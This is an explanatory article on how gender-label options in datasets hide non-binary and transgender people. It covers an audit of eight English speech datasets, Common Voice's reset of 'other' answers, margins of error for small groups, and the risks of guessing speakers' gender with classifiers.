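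Adding "nonbinary" to another model's list of labels changed almost nothing. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used the model InternVL2-8B to label the people in generated pictures as "female", "male" or "unclear". When the researchers repeated the labelling with "nonbinary" as a further choice, the model gave that label to 332 of the 5,675,715 boxes drawn around people, or about one in 17,000. They also checked a sample of the pictures in which the model found no clear gender, to see whether it had put non-binary people in that group, but found mostly blurred or distant figures, covered faces, infants and isolated body parts.

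The contrast is probably due to what a picture can show. Childhood is usually visible, and CLIP had learned from captioned pictures what children tend to look like. Because a picture can't show that someone is non-binary, *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) deliberately gave its human annotators no such label and asked only whether a person's appearance was mainly feminine, mainly masculine or unknown. Adding an option only helps people whom the annotator or model can recognise, which isn't a problem when people fill in a form about themselves.

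Fewer studies retrain a model with a different list of labels. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) comes closest. The researchers trained several algorithms on two datasets, first with one label for everyone of Asian or Pacific Islander origin, then with separate labels for the groups within it. They tested every version on the separate groups. For each group, they measured the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identified, and then calculated the widest difference between any two groups. The most detailed labels did not always produce the smallest difference.

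One likely reason is that splitting a category leaves fewer examples of each group to learn from. The researchers had already dropped any group with fewer than 300 people, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to the smallest ones. It also changed the racial groups that the algorithms took into account, but not the outcome they had to predict. Whether or not detailed labels help in training, the researchers needed them in the test data to compare the groups.

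Detailed groups may matter more when developers use them to correct a model. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the choice of groups can "make or break" such corrections, and advises developers to identify the cause of the bias before correcting for any group that does badly. In *TIDE* (2023), researchers retrained a toxicity model so that its decisions would depend less on identity words. They used either an existing keyword list or a system built on a much larger vocabulary of about 15,000 terms. With the larger vocabulary, deleting an identity word from a comment changed the model's decision less often, but only by about 0.3 percentage points. The two versions also differed in how they found identity words, so the larger vocabulary may not explain all of the improvement.

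Nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, which is to have the same people describe themselves on a short form and a long one, then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels. Kern and colleagues did something similar with the layout of annotation screens, so the method is practical. The voice company could try it with a few thousand volunteers, half of whom would complete the short form first and half the long form first. It would have to test both models against the volunteers' own descriptions, because a test based on the short form would count the missing group's wrong labels as correct.

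## Checking an existing dataset for missing groups

Most developers can't rerun the original form, because they download datasets that other people made. They can still find out a good deal about who is missing, often using only public documents, in six steps:

1. Find the original form and any instructions to annotators. If the dataset's paper leaves out the exact options, the sign-up page or an archived copy of it may show them.
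2. Compare the options on the form with the values in the released file. Any option without a matching value needs an explanation.
3. Search the paper, release notes and data-cleaning code for rules that removed or merged groups.
4. Count the people in each group from the file itself, including those with a blank.
5. Compare each group's share with its share of a reference population that answered a similar question.
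6. Check which groups the published results cover.

### Eight speech datasets

Sheppard and colleagues covered several of these steps in their 2026 audit of six English speech datasets that developers might use to test for unequal performance. For comparison, they added two datasets made with queer communities. They used "queer" to mean anyone in the LGBTQIA+ community, but could count only people whose gender label showed they were queer.

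| Dataset | Speakers | Gender labels | Recruitment | Access and permitted use | Queer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Four listed | Open call online | Open; training and testing | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | About 5,567 | Five listed | Paid speakers | Open; testing only | 1.44% |
| Fair-Speech | 593 | Male, female | Paid speakers | Open; testing only | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Own words | Crowdsourced, at first through personal contacts | Open; training and testing | 0.82% |
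| English Dialects | 120 | Male, female | Crowdsourced, including Google staff, their friends and families | Open; training and testing | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male, female | Volunteers | Open; training and testing | 0% |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | Own words | Social media | Open; clinical use | 45% |
| Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech | 14 | Own words | Word of mouth and social media | After a meeting with the lead researcher; training and testing | 100% |

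The percentages can look more precise than they are. The 0.82% in Edinburgh Accents is one person, and the 1.44% in Casual Conversations is about 80 people.

The audit's queer share also misses some queer speakers because it focuses on gender. Speech datasets rarely record sexual orientation, so a gay man who ticked "male" isn't counted. The first six datasets probably include many such speakers, but nobody can identify them to check how well a recogniser works for them. Because the audit covers only English, it can't show whether the pattern holds in other languages, or in countries where being openly queer is more dangerous.

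### When 0% is not zero

The audit reports 0% for Common Voice, meaning that none of its 94,911 speakers openly identified as transgender or non-binary. But the datasheet for a later release, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), lists 11 transgender and 17 non-binary speakers among 99,724, and rounds both shares to "0.0%".

These 28 people may all have joined or changed their labels after version 22.0, so the later count doesn't prove the audit wrong. Rounding could also explain the discrepancy. A copy of the *release stats* for version 19.0 gives each label's share of recordings to two decimal places, so any label on fewer than about one recording in 200 appears as 0. The datasheet for version 23.0, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, uses whole percentages and has rows only for male, female and "undefined". Anyone with the version 22.0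 file could find out whether the audit was wrong by counting the values in its gender column.

In version 25.0, 78.1% of speakers left the gender field blank, so the 28 speakers are better described as 0.13% of the 21,830 who filled it in than as 0.03% of all speakers.

### Four explanations for a true zero

If the count really is zero, there are four common explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

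| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The form never offered the option | The original form or instructions | English Dialects, L2-ARCTIC |
| The form offered it, but nobody chose it | The form, and a count of zero before any cleaning | Spanish speakers in Common Voice 25.0 |
| People chose it, but somebody removed their answers | An exclusion rule, or an older release with more labels | Fair-Speech |
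| The creators or the speakers withheld it for safety | Access terms, a restricted version, or a statement from the creators | Some of the blanks in Common Voice |

An auditor can't tell from a released file alone whether a group was removed. Fair-Speech's labels are all "male" or "female", and the audit's summary table describes the dataset as binary, although the audit notes elsewhere that the dataset's creators removed the non-binary participants. Someone who saw only the file would conclude that the form offered no other option. Participants could also have been removed from English Dialects and L2-ARCTIC, so an auditor should look for their forms too.

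In the Spanish edition of *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, the rows for "transgender" and "non-binary" contain a dash, which means a true zero. The form offered both options, so it seems nobody chose them. But Attanasio and colleagues had tested speech recognisers on 86 Spanish recordings labelled "other" in version 16.0, so some speakers had previously given an answer other than male or female.

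According to Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding Gender options on Common Voice* (2024), Mozilla replaced the options "male", "female" and "other" with a longer list in February 2024. It converted existing "male" and "female" answers to the new wording but reset "other" to "No Information", because it didn't want to assume why people had chosen it. That concern was reasonable, but Mozilla could have kept the old answers in a separate column, marked with the list of options people had seen. Instead, people whose answers were reset had to come back and choose again if they wanted a label.

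The reset may have affected a lot of recordings. Common Voice's *release stats* (2022) for version 11.0 put "other" at 2% of 2.16 million English recordings, or roughly 43,000. Version 25.0 has 557 English recordings labelled "transgender" or "non-binary". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one volunteer can donate thousands of recordings and some people may have ticked "other" as a joke. Still, an auditor looking only at the latest release would conclude that hardly anyone had ever chosen an option other than male or female.

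Withholding for safety is the hardest explanation to confirm, because creators who hide a label to protect people may not want to reveal that those people are in the dataset. Speakers can also leave the question blank to protect themselves. Mozilla gives safety as one reason for its old three-option list, because gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence in many of the places where it collects speech. An auditor who can't rule out this explanation should ask the creators privately and, if they won't say, record the reason for the zero count as unknown.

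### What the "transgender" option hides

Mozilla gives the question on the current Common Voice form as "What is your sex or gender?", with the options "Male/Masculine", "Female/Feminine", "Intersex", "Transgender", "Non-binary" and "Don't wish to say". Mozilla acknowledges in its announcement that these labels can overlap, but people have to pick just one.

Two trans women with the same identity could therefore appear under different labels. The 11 "transgender" speakers in version 25.0 are only those who chose that label over the others, and many more trans people may be listed as female or male. An error rate for the "transgender" group would also combine trans men and trans women, whose voices may have little in common.

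Casual Conversations avoids some of this by offering "transgender man" and "transgender woman" alongside "cis-man", "cis-woman" and "non-binary". But someone who is both trans and non-binary still has to leave out part of their identity. When participants in the Palette of Transmasculine Voices described themselves in their own words, some combined trans, non-binary and masculine identities.

The form includes "Intersex", but the English datasheet for version 25.0 has no row for it, not even one with a dash. A reader can't tell whether no English speaker chose it or the software that made the table left it out.

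### Too few to compare

Comparing a dataset with a reference population helps show whether a low count is surprising. In the British censuses described earlier, about 0.5% of people gave an answer indicating that they were trans. At that rate, a dataset of 24 speakers, such as L2-ARCTIC, has an 89% chance of including no trans people, and one of 122 has a 54% chance. L2-ARCTIC's count of zero would therefore be unsurprising even if its form had offered more options.

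The same rate would give about 109 people among the 21,830 Common Voice speakers who filled in the gender field, compared with the 28 recorded. This looks like a real shortfall, but Common Voice has contributors from many countries, and some trans speakers will have ticked "male" or "female".

Casual Conversations has nearly three times the census share, so by this standard its queer speakers are over-represented. There are still too few of them for many comparisons. Suppose a developer tests whether a voice assistant carries out a spoken command, with one attempt per speaker, and it fails for 10% of the 80. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

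> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of speakers. Here it gives 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 80), or about 6.6 percentage points either way. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 16.6%. If the assistant really failed for 15% of queer speakers and 10% of everyone else, a test this size would probably miss the difference. The 80 are also divided between three labels, so a separate result for trans men, for example, would be even less certain.

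Halving the margin takes four times as many speakers. To reduce it to 2 points, the developer would need 864 queer speakers. If they remained 1.44% of the total, the whole dataset would need about 60,000 people.

The formula is unsuitable for very small groups. If the assistant worked for all 17 non-binary speakers in Common Voice, the formula would give a margin of zero, though a more suitable method shows that the true failure rate could be nearly 20%. A test on the one queer speaker in Edinburgh Accents would reveal almost nothing about anyone else.

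Word error rates need a different calculation, because each speaker says many words and some people are consistently harder to recognise than others. The margin of error therefore depends mainly on how much speakers differ. If their individual error rates typically varied by 8 points around the average (a standard deviation of 8), the margin for 80 speakers would be 1.96 × 8 ÷ √80, or about 1.8 points. So 80 people may be enough to detect a large gap in word errors. Recording more sentences from each person would make the individual rates more precise, but would add little information about error rates for the rest of the group.

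Even these small groups may be absent from the published results. The standard English test set for Common Voice 25.0 has 16,403 of the 2.57 million recordings. A proportional share of the 401 non-binary recordings would be two or three. A developer who reports an error rate on this test set has hardly tested their system on non-binary speakers, whatever options the form offered. Researchers also can't repeat the comparison by Attanasio and colleagues on a newer release, because the "other" label no longer exists.

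### Repairing the labels

Suppose the voice company has already released its recordings with the two-option gender column. If it kept its volunteers' contact details and has permission to use them, it can send the volunteers a better form. This is the only way to correct their labels without guessing. Some won't reply, and those who have most to fear from a label may be the least likely to reply. The company should mark which labels come from the new form, and not treat a missing reply as confirmation of the old answer.

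The new answers may also come long after the recordings. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) points out that queer people's speech can change considerably, for instance through voice coaching or hormone therapy. A volunteer who recorded sentences in 2022 and now describes himself as a man may not want that label on his old recordings, or may want them deleted, so the company should ask him.

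Asking participants again would be easier if the project had planned for it. Andrews and colleagues recommend considering "dynamic consent", in which participants use a website or similar tool to decide how others may use their data, either once for everything or case by case. A board of participants could also make some of these decisions. Common Voice lets contributors change their gender label at any time, but many have no profile to update.

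If the company can't reach its volunteers, it can at least document the gap. This costs almost nothing and warns later users against reading too much into the data. For Common Voice, an entry might read:

> Speakers could report their own gender, but the question was optional and allowed only one choice. About 78% of English speakers have no answer recorded. "Other" answers given before February 2024 are now blank. There are too few transgender and non-binary speakers to calculate reliable error rates.

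The company could also withdraw the gender column and keep the recordings. This makes sense if the labels could expose people, or if they came from annotators and the file presents them as the speakers' own answers. But nobody could then use the dataset to compare women with men, and the company can't recall copies that people already have. For a self-reported column with two options, it is usually better to keep the labels and state what the form offered.

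### Why guessing repeats the fault

A quicker way to fill the gaps is to have software guess each speaker's gender. cTatu wanted male and female voices for a speech synthesis project and had built a small model to tell them apart. In the Mozilla forum post *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, cTatu proposed running the model in each contributor's browser and letting people correct its mistakes.

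The person replying for Common Voice refused to apply a classifier to existing recordings, because contributors who gave no gender had not agreed to have it inferred from their voices. The respondent added that the licence didn't stop other people from doing so, but urged cTatu to consider the ethics.

Besides the problem of consent, a model with two outputs would classify all 77,894 English speakers without a gender label as men or women. If 0.5% of them were non-binary, about 390 people whose gender is now left blank would get a wrong label. The new column would also look complete, so later users would have less reason to ask who was missing.

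Adding a "non-binary" output wouldn't solve this. Suppose a model recognised 80% of those 390 people and wrongly gave the label to only 2% of everyone else. It would find about 310 non-binary speakers and mislabel about 1,550 others, so five out of six people given the label wouldn't be non-binary. Real accuracy would probably be much lower. Sanchez, Ross and Markl note in *Beyond the binary* (2024) that people who have been through a testosterone puberty, including most cisgender men, many trans men, some trans women and many non-binary people, tend to have lower voices. The model would also produce a list of suspected queer people, which is one of the harms the audit warns about.

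Labels are also hard to repair because a "speaker" in Common Voice is not always one person. According to the forum thread, some people let a partner record from the same account, while others record under several identifiers because they don't log in. Even a correct answer on a profile may therefore be attached to somebody else's voice.

### Recording new speakers with the community

None of these repairs adds speakers to the dataset. If a group is missing from the recordings, someone has to record its members, and Sheppard and colleagues argue in the audit that the usual ways of building speech datasets make this difficult.

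The audit found a lower queer share in Common Voice than in Edinburgh Accents, even though Common Voice has 778 times as many speakers and an open call should in theory reach everyone if it grows large enough. The comparison is weak because the Edinburgh figure depends on one person and most Common Voice speakers gave no gender. But the general point that scale does not ensure inclusion is sound. Recruiting 60,000 people to find 864 would be wasteful when a project could look for those 864 directly.

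Recruiting people directly engages them more but is less efficient, because earning their trust takes time. Queer researchers built the two community datasets this way, through word of mouth and social media, after an ethics review. The datasets have only 14 and 20 speakers, too few for most performance tests, though neither project set out to provide one. Of the other six datasets, only Edinburgh Accents disclosed an ethics review, but the rest may have had one.

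Community recruitment can also miss people. In their companion paper, Sheppard and colleagues give the example of Queer in AI, a network of researchers whose members mostly come from richer countries and speak English. Recruiting there would leave out many other queer people, and the project should state this in the dataset's documentation. If the project plans to compare the new recordings with older ones, it should also record some speakers from outside the community, using the same equipment and sentences. Otherwise, a difference in error rates might come from the microphones.

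Sheppard and colleagues would involve the community before anyone decides what to record. Conversations about queer life would show how well a speech recogniser handles the words people use, but they might capture intimate details that speakers later want removed. Recordings of people reading commands aloud would be safer but less informative. The companion paper's main example is StammerTalk, a project started by speech researchers who stutter, which collected both conversations and read commands from people in an online stuttering community. Participants said they felt empowered, although the core team had designed the project without them.

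The audit also describes a tension between opening data so more developers can test their systems and letting speakers control who uses their voices and for what. The Mid-Atlantic dataset has restricted access, whereas the Palette of Transmasculine Voices is open to all but meant for clinical work such as voice coaching. StammerTalk's community wanted its recordings made public, even though other researchers recommend strict security for speech affected by neurological disorders. Researchers can't know which arrangement speakers would prefer without asking them, and speakers may disagree. Those who don't want a public release could still let a few approved researchers use their recordings.
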